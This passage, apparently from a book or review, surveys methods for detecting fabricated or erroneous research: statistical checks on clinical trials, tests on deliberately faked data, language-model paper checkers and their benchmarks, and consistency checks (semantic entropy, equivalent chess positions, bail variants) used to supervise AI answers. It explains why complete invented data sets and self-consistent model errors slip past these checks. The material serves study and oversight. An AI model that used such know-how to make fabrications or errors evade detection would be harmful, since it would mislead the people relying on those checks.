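The trials for which the journal requested individual data were not a random sample. Before March 2019, Carlisle requested spreadsheets for 16 of 314 trials, each time because something looked suspicious, such as text copied from another paper or earlier false data from the same authors. After that, the journal routinely requested them from authors in the countries that submitted the most manuscripts: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. *Risk of bias and problematic trials* (Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall, 2024) reports that the journal also requested the data behind any trial it had provisionally accepted.

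The early requests hardly affect the 44%, because the rate was 43% (59 of 137) under the routine policy. The choice of countries matters more for the 26%. In the routine period, Carlisle judged 34 of 108 trials with spreadsheets from the seven countries to be fatally flawed, but only one of 29 from elsewhere. Roughly 40% of the trials in each group had some false data. However, many of the 29 had probably been provisionally accepted, so they may have been better than average.

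The 26% is therefore a poor estimate for medical trials in general. It is safer to say that at least 8% of the 526 submissions (43 trials) were fatally flawed in Carlisle's judgment. The true share could be higher, because he could not examine the data behind most of the rest. The gap between 44% and 2% is so large that selection probably doesn't explain all of it. Most of the false data he found was visible only in a spreadsheet.

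#### One person's judgment

Carlisle alone decided what counted as false and which flaws were fatal. He knew who had written each trial, and he acknowledges that he was less inclined to trust authors who had previously submitted a fatally flawed one. He also asks whether he might have been biased against submissions from China and Egypt. Nobody independently judged the same spreadsheets, so there is no way to know how often a second assessor would have agreed. Carlisle did publish his reasons for each trial, which lets readers compare his threshold with their own. (The paper gives the number of fatally flawed trials as 43 in most places and 44 in one, an inconsistency that probably has a dull explanation.)

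"False data" included possible accidents, such as incorrect calculations. The journal published two of the trials after their authors corrected what looked like minor, unintentional errors. Carlisle called a trial "fatally flawed" if he thought a journal would have retracted it had the problems come to light after publication, whether the authors had lied or been incompetent. Neither label proves fraud. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* argues that data can show that a publication is unreliable, but only an investigation can establish why.

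Bramley and colleagues examined 209 of the same submissions and found little else that distinguished the 35 that Carlisle had judged fatally flawed. Researchers had registered 94% of the fatally flawed trials in advance, compared with 93% of the others, and the p-values for the main results looked similar. The fatally flawed trials had fewer authors, with a median of five instead of seven. All 35 took place at a single hospital or other center, but so did 168 of the other 174. A standard assessment of bias rated 34% of the fatally flawed trials as high risk, compared with 44% of trials with less serious problems.

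Carlisle had obtained individual data for all 35. Such data are often unavailable after publication. Authors promised open data for only six of the 209 manuscripts and offered it on request for another 28. Bramley and colleagues relied on Carlisle's classification without rechecking it, so their study does not independently confirm it.

### Experiments with known fakes

Detection rates are hard to measure when nobody knows for certain which studies are fake. *Contributions towards understanding and building sustainable science* (Hartgerink, 2020) describes two experiments that avoided this problem by asking researchers to fabricate results.

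The first study used anchoring, a well-known psychological effect. People tend to give a higher estimate of a mountain's height after considering whether it is higher than a very large number than after considering a small one. Hartgerink and colleagues asked psychologists to invent means and SDs for four anchoring studies. They paid $30 for each set of results and a $50 bonus for the three that were hardest to detect. They compared the 39 invented sets with 36 genuine ones from a large international project.

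One test checked for too many high p-values among results that were supposed to show no effect, much as Carlisle's method does with baseline variables. It flagged 12 of the 39 fakes but also six of the 36 genuine sets, which was no better than chance overall. The best test checked for SDs that were too similar to one another. It caught nine fakes (23%) and raised no false alarms, although with only 36 genuine sets the actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 8%. Hartgerink and colleagues found this version only after the one they had planned failed. Another version, which wrongly assumed that answers to very different questions would vary equally, flagged all 75 sets.

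The size of the reported effects also helped distinguish fabricated data from genuine data. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median anchoring effect was .89 in the fabricated sets and .66 in the genuine sets. In each of the four studies, more than half of the fabricated effects were larger than every genuine one.

In the second experiment, 28 researchers invented data for each participant in a Stroop test, which measures how much longer people take to name the color of a word's ink when the word names a different color. Hartgerink and colleagues compared the fabricated data sets with 21 genuine ones. The spread of the standard deviations separated all the fabricated sets from all the genuine ones, and only three fabricated sets had effect sizes within the genuine range. Tests of whether first or last digits occurred at the expected rates did no better than chance.

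The researchers could separate genuine from fabricated data perfectly only because they had genuine data from the same experiment for comparison. By the usual p-value thresholds, the SD test would have flagged all 49 data sets, including the genuine ones. Few investigators have 21 trustworthy data sets from the experiment they are checking. *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools*, the 2019 working paper on the experiments, therefore advises against widespread automatic screening.

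Hartgerink's participants may not have fabricated data the way real fraudsters do. In the master's thesis *Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?*, Crone (2025) instead used 70 psychology articles that journals had retracted for fabricated or falsified data, along with 366 other articles from the same journals and years on similar topics. Crone also tested GRIM and GRIMMER, which Hartgerink and colleagues could not use with their data.

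The arithmetic checks were almost useless for telling the two groups apart. In the retracted articles, 98.0% of the testable means passed GRIM, compared with 98.5% in the others. For GRIMMER, the figures were 97.6% and 98.5%. Crone often had to estimate group sizes by dividing the total number of participants equally, which makes both tests less accurate. Statcheck, which recalculates p-values, found fewer inconsistencies in the retracted articles (5.9% of results) than in the others (9.3%). Crone suggests that people who fabricate data may take extra care with their reporting.

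A test for unusual sets of p-values flagged none of the retracted articles and 3% of the others. Effect size was again the best indicator. The typical difference between groups was 0.95 SDs in the retracted articles and 0.57 in the others. Crone had enough data to compare 36 retracted articles with their own matched articles, and 19 of the 36 retracted articles (53%) had significantly larger effects.

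That 53% probably overstates how well effect sizes would detect fabricated data in general. It leaves out the 34 retracted articles that could not be tested, and Crone did not measure how often the same test would flag an honest article. The sample contains only fraud that somebody had already noticed, possibly because the effects were implausibly large. Many of the retracted articles also came from one social psychologist, Diederik Stapel.

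| Test | Fake or suspect work flagged | Other work flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline groups too alike or different, one in 10,000 | 8 of 72 retracted trials (11%) | 82 of 5,015 trials (1.6%) |
| Baseline groups too alike or different, one in 100 | 12 of 73 trials with false data (16%) | 13 of 453 trials (3%) |
| SDs too similar | 9 of 39 known fakes (23%) | 0 of 36 genuine sets |
| Effects too large | 19 of 36 retracted articles (53%) | Not measured |
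| GRIM | 2.0% of means in retracted articles | 1.5% of means in other articles |

The rates in the first two rows are close to those in the earlier Bayes example, where passing the check lowered the probability of a wrong conclusion only from 30% to 28%.

### Why a complete invented data set passes

Someone who makes up a mean and an SD directly may choose a pair that no data could produce. But if software calculates the figures from a complete set of invented records, they are consistent with one another, so GRIM, GRIMMER and the other hard checks detect no error.

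A famous example is a study by the political scientists Michael LaCour and Donald Green, published in *Science* in December 2014. It reported that a short doorstep conversation with a gay canvasser could produce a lasting increase in support for same-sex marriage. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla wanted to run a similar study but could not get nearly as many people to respond. In May 2015, they and Peter Aronow published a list of irregularities in the original study.

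The participants' initial attitudes matched the results of an existing national survey almost exactly, although they supposedly came from different people. Their attitudes were also more stable from one survey to the next than real people's answers usually are. The company that had supposedly carried out the surveys said it knew nothing about the project. None of these findings was an arithmetical impossibility, and the first and third relied on information from outside the paper. Green, who had not collected the data, asked for a retraction, and *Science* retracted the paper that month. LaCour admitted giving false information about funding and payments to participants but stood by the results.

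Language models have made it easier to fabricate complete data sets. In 2023, Andrea Taloni and colleagues reported in *JAMA Ophthalmology* that GPT-4 had generated records of 300 eyes for a nonexistent trial of two eye operations, with results that favored the operation they had specified. The journal *Nature* asked two specialists in research integrity, Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu, to examine the data. They found that many patients' names did not match their recorded sex, that too many ages ended in 7 or 8, and that eyesight before the operation did not correlate with eyesight afterward.

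GRIM does not test for these flaws, and neither would be visible in a published table of averages. A mismatch between name and sex shows up within a single row of data, while a missing correlation can be seen only across many rows. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so today's fakes may be harder to detect.

### Combining the checks with other evidence

People who write systematic reviews, which pool the results of many trials, have to decide whether to include a trial without knowing whether it took place as described. INSPECT-SR, a tool released in 2025, guides them through that decision. Its developers started with 102 possible checks, collected comments from 71 people in 16 countries and expanded the list to 116. They then reduced it to a much shorter set of questions in four areas:

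- whether a journal has retracted the paper or published a warning about it
- how the researchers ran the trial, including whether they registered it in advance, had ethical approval and could plausibly have recruited so many patients so quickly
- whether the text or figures appear to be copied
- whether the results contain impossible numbers, contradictions or implausible baseline data

The reviewer judges each area and then makes an overall judgment. Consistency checks are therefore only part of the evidence, and one failed check need not decide the overall judgment. Other kinds of evidence help because someone who invents a consistent table may still have forgotten to register the trial, or may claim an implausible recruitment rate, such as 400 patients in a month at a small hospital.

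Still, some of this evidence may not distinguish well between fabricated and genuine trials. For example, nearly all of the fatally flawed trials in Bramley and colleagues' study were registered. INSPECT-SR also relies mainly on published reports, so it cannot reveal the copied rows that Carlisle found in spreadsheets. A reviewer with serious doubts can ask the authors for the individual participant data and leave the trial out of the main analysis if they do not provide it.

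## How much more does a language model find when it reads the whole paper?

The checks on published numbers need particular figures in a particular form. A language model can read a paper's prose, tables and equations together, so it can look for conflicts that no fixed formula covers. For example, the text of a 2022 robotics paper gives 500 optimization steps per run, but a table five pages later gives 1,000. The hard part is recognizing that the sentence and the table row describe the same thing, after which comparing the two numbers is trivial.

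A model can also follow a derivation. A proof in a 2024 machine learning paper assumed that the size of a sum equals the sum of the sizes. For ordinary numbers, where size means distance from zero, this fails for 3 and −2, whose sum has size 1 but whose sizes add up to 5. The mistake was easy to repair because the proof needed only a weaker rule, which is true, that the size of a sum is never larger than the sum of the sizes.

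Both examples come from *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025), a study of mistakes in published AI research.

### What GPT-5 flagged in 2,500 papers

Bianchi and colleagues built a checker from OpenAI's model GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 papers that two leading AI conferences and a journal had published between 2018 and 2025. It works in two stages:

1. One copy of GPT-5 reads the paper and lists objective mistakes, such as wrong calculations, invalid proof steps and statements that contradict each other.
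2. A second copy rechecks each item, removes false alarms and labels the remaining mistakes that may be substantive. These are mistakes that could change some results, alter their interpretation or confuse a typical reader in a way that is not obvious.

Both copies had instructions to ignore novelty, writing quality and experimental design, so the checker was not looking for design flaws such as patients choosing their own treatment.

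The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of the papers. About 27% of papers had at least one flag labeled substantive. Just over half of all flags concerned mathematics. For NeurIPS papers, the average rose from 3.8 flags per paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. It also rose when the checker saw only the first ten pages of each paper, so longer appendices alone don't explain the increase.

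To check the flags, the researchers randomly chose 60 papers with at least one substantive flag and read all 316 flags in them. They confirmed 263, or 83.2%. Some false alarms arose when software converted the PDF to text. In one case, it dropped a square root sign, turning a correct formula into a wrong one.

The researchers judged 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes to be substantive. The checker had labeled only 62 of those 86 as substantive, so someone who read only the flags with that label would have missed 24. People also disagreed with one another about which mistakes were substantive.

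That is one substantive mistake for about every four flags. Claesen and colleagues had to review about nine statcheck flags for each one that changed a result's significance. The comparison overstates GPT-5's advantage, because every paper in the sample had at least one substantive flag, and because a substantive mistake can confuse readers without changing any conclusion. But some of the mistakes were serious. In a 2020 paper on optimal control, one invalid step undermined three of the four main theoretical results.

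The checker costs less than $0.50 per paper, so most of the expense is in reading the flags. It also proposed corrections for 207 of 240 confirmed mistakes, and 157 of those corrections were right.

### Are planted errors easier to find?

To measure how many mistakes the checker misses, Bianchi and colleagues made three copies of each of five papers they had co-written and planted six mistakes in every copy. The checker found 60% of the 90 mistakes, averaged over three runs. If this rate and the 83.2% confirmation rate for flags both applied to all 2,500 papers, the average paper would contain 4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 ≈ 6.5 mistakes.

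The 60% may not apply to natural errors, though, because a planted error is an edit to a finished paper, and the rest of the paper still describes the original. Suppose a new program is 2.25 times as fast as the old one. An author who times it badly and gets 2.5 will report 2.5 in the abstract, the table and the conclusion. If someone plants the error by changing the abstract, the table will still give 2.25. The planted error resembles a typing error, which is the easiest kind to catch. The model may also have seen the original paper during training, which could make an altered passage stand out.

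Planted errors can also be harder to find than natural ones. For *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to insert errors that would break a main claim of a recent machine learning paper. The models could change several passages to keep each error consistent with the surrounding text. Each model then searched for its own errors, and the researchers discarded the ones it found. Only 468 (5%) of GPT-5's 9,154 errors passed this and the other filters. The final benchmark has 713 errors, one per altered paper. People examined 118 of the inserted errors, judged 110 to be valid and noticed no surface inconsistencies.

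Five models then read the altered papers and each listed up to ten suspicious passages, most serious first. GPT-5 did best, but it listed the planted error only 39.1% of the time and ranked it first only 9.0% of the time. The other four models, from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and xAI, listed it between 19.8% and 35.2% of the time. These errors are closer to claims that are wrong but internally consistent, which probably explains part of the gap between 39% and 60%. The filtering also explains some of it, since GPT-5 found 44% of the errors written by Gemini but only 31% of those it wrote itself, all of which it had already missed once.

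Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, took the opposite approach and made sure that evidence against each error remained in the paper. The 145 errors were spread over 55 conference submissions. When Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large wrote ordinary peer reviews, they mentioned only 12.1% of the errors. Neither model detected any of the reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy gets worse with depth in a paper whose tables show it improving. Telling the models to cross-check numbers and figures raised the overall rate to 22.2%.

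Both models are far behind current ones, so these rates are a poor guide to what a model can find today. The effect of the instruction is more useful. A model writing a general review may not check for contradictions, so a review that mentions none is weak evidence that the paper has none.

### Errors that authors admitted

Natural errors make a more realistic test. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a collection of 91 errors from 83 papers in ten fields. Each paper's authors had acknowledged the errors, and 32 of the errors led to retraction. The best of ten models, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of its flags matched a listed error.

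The 6.1% probably understates how often o3 was right. Son and colleagues counted every flag that wasn't on their list as false because they thought further errors were very unlikely. But Bianchi and colleagues later confirmed more than four mistakes per paper in their sample of 60, so some of o3's unlisted flags may have been correct.

o3's success rate depended heavily on the type of error. Given four attempts, it found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images. Only 18 of the 91 errors were mismatched values between text, tables and figures, the type most similar to those the arithmetic checks are designed to catch.

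Newer systems do much better, at least in mathematics. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 29 of SPOT's errors, all in equations or proofs from mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 (55.2%) in a single reading. The Paper Assistant Tool, which splits a paper into sections and spends more computation on the difficult ones, found 26 (89.7%). These figures are not comparable with o3's 21.1%, because that figure covers every type of error and was scored more strictly. Jayaram and colleagues accepted any description that was logically equivalent to the known error.

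*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, 2026) describes MathErrataBench, which tests the most recent models on 200 mathematics preprints with 717 known issues, most of them based on the authors' corrections in later versions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found 77.4% of the issues, including 45 of the 47 serious ones. The next best models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, each found between 52% and 54%.

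| Study | Errors to find | Models | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | 90 planted in AI papers | GPT-5 in two stages | 60% |
| Xi and colleagues | 713 planted to break a main claim | GPT-5 and four others | 39% at best |
| Alharbi | 145 planted contradictions | Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large | 12%, or 22% with an instruction to cross-check |
| Son and colleagues | 91 natural errors in ten fields | o3 and nine others | 21% at best |
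| Jayaram and colleagues | 29 natural errors in equations and proofs | Gemini 3.1 Pro, alone and in the Paper Assistant Tool | 55% alone, 90% in the tool |
| *K2-Horizon* | 717 natural issues in mathematics preprints | GPT-6 Astra and ten others | 77% at best |

A high score is less impressive if a model gets it by flagging almost everything, and the benchmark did not penalize extra reports. GPT-6 Astra reported about 15 issues per preprint, compared with two to seven for the other models. On average, it found just under three of the known issues in each preprint, so about 12 of its 15 reports matched no known issue. Some of those may be real mistakes that the authors never corrected, but nobody has counted them. Jayaram and colleagues did not report a false alarm rate either. They surveyed authors who had used the tool before submitting to two conferences, and only 56% at one and 65% at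 the other rated its feedback as mostly or entirely factual.

The benchmarks of natural errors also have a selection problem, since they include only mistakes that someone noticed. Son and colleagues further excluded any error that a reader could not identify from the paper alone.

The best results all come from mathematics and computer science, where most of the argument is in the paper. A reader can find a gap in a proof from the proof alone. A medical paper only summarizes what happened in the clinic, so even a model that reads it perfectly cannot detect that a nurse typed 2 instead of 7. GPT-6 Astra's 77% is therefore a poor guide to how it would perform on clinical trials.

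In research based on data, arithmetic checks catch an estimated 3% of consequential honest errors, assuming they cover 50% of papers. A language model can read almost any paper, so using one would raise coverage to nearly 100% and the share of errors caught to about 6%. It can also test many more relations than a fixed formula can, which should raise that share further, but nobody has measured by how much. It would still miss most errors that arise before the data exist, unless it can spot them from the description of the method.

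### Contradictions and remembered facts

One of the mistakes GPT-5 flagged was in a 2018 paper that described a data set of 30 million pairs and a model trained on the first 15 million. Those figures are consistent with each other, but GPT-5 reported that the data set has only about 0.3 million pairs, and a human reviewer confirmed it. GPT-5 had no search tool, so it must have learned the true size during its own training.

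The model checked the size of the data set against its memory, so this was an external check. The conflict between 500 and 1,000 optimization steps was an internal contradiction. A reader can confirm the contradiction by comparing two pages of the paper, without relying on the model's knowledge of robotics, but has to look up the size of the data set elsewhere. The model's flag about the size would have been worded just as confidently if its memory had been wrong.

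Background knowledge can also cause false alarms. One paper used the letter Z for a list of probabilities and defined it clearly. The checker flagged this as an error, probably because other papers usually use it for something else. Authors who tried the Paper Assistant Tool often complained about wrong dates and outdated knowledge. Jayaram and colleagues responded by improving the tool's access to web search, which gives readers a source to check.

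A model learns both facts and mathematical rules from its training data, but any true claim has to obey the rules, and a reader can verify a violation without trusting the model. A 2021 paper claimed that its method always gives different networks different summaries. GPT-5 flagged a gap in the proof, and a human reviewer then disproved the theorem using two networks, each consisting of two unconnected points. The points had the values 0 and 2 in one network and 1 and 3 in the other. The method allows a processing step that swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, and it summarizes a network by pooling the values from before and after that step. Both networks therefore get the summary 0, 1, 2, 3.

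Bianchi and colleagues sorted mistakes by where they appeared in the paper, not by what the checker needed to know to find them. Their 263 confirmed mistakes therefore include an unknown number that required knowledge from outside the paper, so the 83.2% does not measure internal checking alone.

### Can a model judge which research is worth doing?

Two research proposals can both be free of contradictions even though one is much more worth pursuing. A consistency check has no relation to test between them, and often nobody can look up the right answer, so researchers compare a model's choices with those of experts.

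Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) did this for AI safety research in *TASTE*. Ten researchers in the field scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. In each of the benchmark's 92 pairs of proposals, one researcher felt strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores favored the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. Before the discussions, and without the filter for confidence, researchers had agreed only 53% of the time, which is close to chance.

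The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the expert labels on 60% of pairs. The margin of error was about ten percentage points, so this result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Most other models scored closer to 50%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

Part of the problem may be fixable. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the experts on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it agreed with them on only about a quarter of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, although the scoring guide discouraged this. Removing the question raised accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

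Scoring finished papers is also hard for language models. In Alharbi's study, human reviewers gave clear rejections an average of 3.4 out of 10 and clear acceptances an average of 6.8. The two models, reading only the text, gave both groups averages between 7.0 and 7.2.

None of this proves that the experts are right when a model disagrees with them. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had models choose between possible next steps for 19 machine learning papers and deliberately did not treat the human authors' choices as correct. Different models sometimes shared a preference that the human authors did not. Their agreement is weak evidence for the preference, because the models may have picked it up from similar training data.

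A consistency check can still expose some bad judgments of merit. When Baig and colleagues reversed the order of the two proposals, the probability that models gave to a particular proposal being better changed by as much as 25 percentage points. Order doesn't affect merit, so at least one of the two probabilities must be wrong, whichever proposal is better. The models that changed their answers most also tended to agree least with the experts.

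## Can consistency checks find errors in AI answers that people cannot judge?

Someone supervising an AI system may be unable to judge its answers, just as most readers of a clinical trial cannot repeat the trial. The supervisor and the reader can still look for contradictions, which reveal an error even to someone who doesn't know the right answer.

A supervisor checking a model also has an advantage over a reader checking a paper, who can test only the numbers the paper reports. The supervisor can ask the model thousands of related questions, each in a separate conversation so that the model cannot adjust an answer to match an earlier one. This need not be expensive. Fluri and colleagues spent less than $2,000 on model queries for their forecasting and bail experiments.

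An answer can affect what it describes, which complicates consistency checks. If customers read a forecast that their bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and make the bank fail. The correct probability then depends on whether anyone publishes the forecast, so two different answers could both be right. Fluri and colleagues note that their method does not handle such cases.

### Equivalent chess positions

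Chess engines are far stronger than any human, so not even a grandmaster can reliably tell whether an engine has evaluated a position correctly. But an amateur can tell when two positions are equivalent. Fluri and colleagues used this to test Leela Chess Zero, a free engine that rates positions from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (a certain win). They used four relations:

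- Rotated or mirrored boards: if there are no pawns and nobody can castle, direction doesn't matter in chess, so turning or reflecting the board should not change the evaluation.
- Swapped colors: giving White's position to Black and Black's to White should not change the evaluation for the player to move.
- Forced moves: if a player has only one legal move, making it should not change that player's prospects.
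- Recommended moves: making the move that the engine considers best should hardly change them either.

The table shows how often the two evaluations differed by more than a given amount.

| Check | Positions | Above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or mirrored boards | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
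| Swapped colors | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | Less than 0.01% |

A gap of 0.5 is large, equal to a difference of 25 percentage points in the chance of winning if the chance of a draw stays the same. Whatever the correct evaluation is, at least one of the two must be off by at least half the gap. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%, because the move allowed White to checkmate.

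The four rates are not directly comparable. For the rotated and mirrored boards, Fluri and colleagues generated artificial positions and recorded the largest gap across seven transformations of each, so every position had several chances to fail. Small gaps after a recommended move are not errors, since the outcome becomes more certain as the game goes on. Leela always evaluates a position from the point of view of the player to move, so it probably receives almost the same input for two boards with swapped colors. Passing a check is little evidence of good judgment if the engine's design nearly guarantees that it will pass.

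More computation made Leela more consistent. In the main tests, it examined 400 possible continuations, called nodes, before giving an evaluation. With eight times as many nodes, the share of recommended moves with a gap above 0.05 fell from 19.5% to 6.5%, and the share above 0.25 fell from 0.2% to 0.03%. Failures became 3 to 6.6 times rarer, depending on the threshold.

Random testing finds few large failures because they are so rare, so Fluri and colleagues also searched for them deliberately. Their program started with 1,000 random positions, kept those with the largest gaps, swapped pieces between them, made small random changes and repeated the process. Random testing found a gap above 0.75 in 0.01% of 50,000 positions, or about five. The deliberate search found one in 0.09%, or about 45, and two further runs found one in 0.2% and 0.08%. These higher rates don't measure how often the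 engine errs in ordinary games, but they show that a random sample with no serious errors is weak evidence that none exist.

Engines of equal strength can also differ in consistency. Fluri and colleagues tested two versions of another engine, Stockfish, after adjusting both to play about as well as Leela. The version with a neural network had gaps above 0.5 on 1.8% of rotated or mirrored boards, compared with 0.4% for the version with handwritten rules. The handwritten version needed about 50 times as many nodes to reach the same strength, which probably explains its better result. When it examined only as many nodes as the neural network version, its failure rate rose to 6.9%.

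### Legal decisions

In law, people often disagree about the right answer, and sometimes nobody can find out what it is. If a judge keeps a suspect in jail, for example, nobody learns whether that person would have committed another crime if released. But a suspect should not get a better outcome for having a worse criminal record.

Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, whether to grant bail to 1,560 real suspects. They also invented ten variants of each suspect, five with a more serious record and five with a less serious one. For 78 suspects (5%), the model's answer moved in the wrong direction on at least one variant. The answer switched between yes and no for only ten of these suspects, while the other 68 cases involved an answer of "undecided".

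The low rate does not show that the decisions were good, because a model that denied bail to everyone would pass all of these tests. Fluri and colleagues suggest that the model was fairly consistent because each case contained only a few facts, which makes it easy to follow a simple rule, whether or not the rule is fair.

The researchers also tested a smaller model that predicts whether a case involves a human rights violation. When they reworded one randomly chosen fact, the model changed its verdict only in cases where its predicted probability of a violation had been close to 50%. But when they reworded the fact to which the model gave the most weight, half of its "no violation" verdicts flipped. As in chess, a targeted search found far more failures, though this one required access to the model's internal workings. The test also relied on the reworded facts keeping their original meaning.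 The researchers checked this by hand but acknowledged that they might have missed some mistakes.

### Asking the same question many times

Relations like these take some thought to find. A simpler method is to ask a language model the same question several times. Models usually generate text partly at random, so an uncertain model may give different answers.

The answers need not match word for word. "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing, and counting them as different would make the model look unsure when it is not. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by measuring how much the meaning varies:

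1. Ask the model the question several times. They used ten answers for most of their tests.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which another language model or a specialized program can judge.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, a measure of how spread out the answers are.

In its simplest form, the formula is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If all the answers mean the same thing, H is zero. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives an example in which a small model answered a multiple-choice question five times with D, A, B, D and C. The shares are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, so H is 1.92 bits. The highest possible value for five answers to a question without fixed options is 2.32, when all five differ. The right answer was B, which the model gave only once.

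If a question has only one right answer and the model gives two different ones, at least one of them is wrong. But the supervisor usually wants to know whether a particular answer is wrong, and semantic entropy is only a soft check of that. The program can also group answers incorrectly. Farquhar and colleagues asked when a British broadcaster launched its digital service, and some answers gave the year 1998 while others gave 1 October 1998. The program put these in different groups and flagged the answer as doubtful, although both versions were correct.

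#### How well does it work?

Researchers usually score such detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

For example, suppose two wrong answers have entropies of 1.9 and 0, and two right answers have entropies of 0.7 and 0. These make four pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The first wrong answer has a higher entropy than both right ones, which adds 2 points. The second has the same entropy as one right answer, which adds half a point, and a lower entropy than the other, which adds nothing. The AUROC is 2.5/4 = 0.625.

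Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of tasks and models, using 2023 versions of LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral. Its average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a version that ignored meaning. They said the method does not help when a model is systematically wrong, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception.

### Errors that a model repeats

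Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how serious this limitation is. They took a model's main answer to each of a set of science and trivia questions, then sampled 15 more answers per question. They called a wrong main answer a self-consistent error if all 15 others meant the same thing, and an inconsistent error if any of them differed in meaning.

Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 for inconsistent errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent errors. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 12B and two sizes of Qwen2.5.

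The second result follows almost from the definition. If a model always gives the same wrong answer, the entropy is zero, and no right answer can have a lower one. The AUROC is then at most 0.5, and it is lower whenever the program treats different wordings of a right answer as different answers. (Some results were slightly above 0.5, so the detector's scores cannot have matched the definition exactly.) More importantly, the experiment showed that these errors do not go away as models get bigger. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer with size, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Repeated sampling therefore misses a larger share of bigger models' errors.

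A later study, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), tested larger models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. In the study, 53 participants in a graduate course put the questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models 50 times each. Ding also ran a small test of Anthropic's Claude models, with 48 questions and ten answers to each. The table compares how often the most common answer was wrong overall with how often it was wrong when at least 80% of the answers agreed.

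| Model | Wrong overall | Wrong when at least 80% agreed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 42% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42% | 36% |

For GPT-4.1, strong agreement was only a weak sign of correctness. It occurred on 77% of the questions, and almost half of those answers were wrong. Agreement was more informative for Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and answered without reasoning step by step, so its error rates are a poor guide to current models. Some questions may also have had the wrong answer marked as correct.

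Changing a question can expose errors that repeating it does not. Ding tested 48 questions with their four options in three different orders, which should not affect which option a model picks. GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer was the same in all three orders for only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's for 56%. Each model usually gave the same answer when the order stayed fixed. Some of that consistency came from a bias toward certain positions in the list, which asking the identical question 50 times could not have revealed.

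#### Does reasoning help?

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. To find out how this affects repeated errors, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched on and off and everything else unchanged. Each model answered every question eight times.

Reasoning made wrong answers more likely to match. On one set of mathematics problems, the probability that two wrong answers from the smaller model matched rose from 38% to 51%. The probability rose in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five sets of questions. But reasoning also made errors rarer. On average, the share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 37% to 14%. A supervisor would therefore have fewer errors to find, but repeated sampling would be less likely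 to reveal each one.

### Does a second model help?

If a model keeps making a mistake, another model might not make it. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently gave the same wrong answer for only 9.6% of Qwen2.5 14B's self-consistent errors. They used this to build a detector that reads the internal activity of both the model that answered and a second model that processes the answer. When they trained it on one set of questions and tested it on the other, its AUROC for self-consistent errors was between 0.79 and 0.88, compared with 0.69 to 0.79 for a detector that read only the first model. However, someone has to supply right and wrong answers to train it.

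A simpler approach needs no such training. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how improbable the words of one model's answer are according to a second model. This measure predicted errors better than the first model's own uncertainty did on tests of general knowledge, trivia and arithmetic.

#### How often do models make the same mistake?

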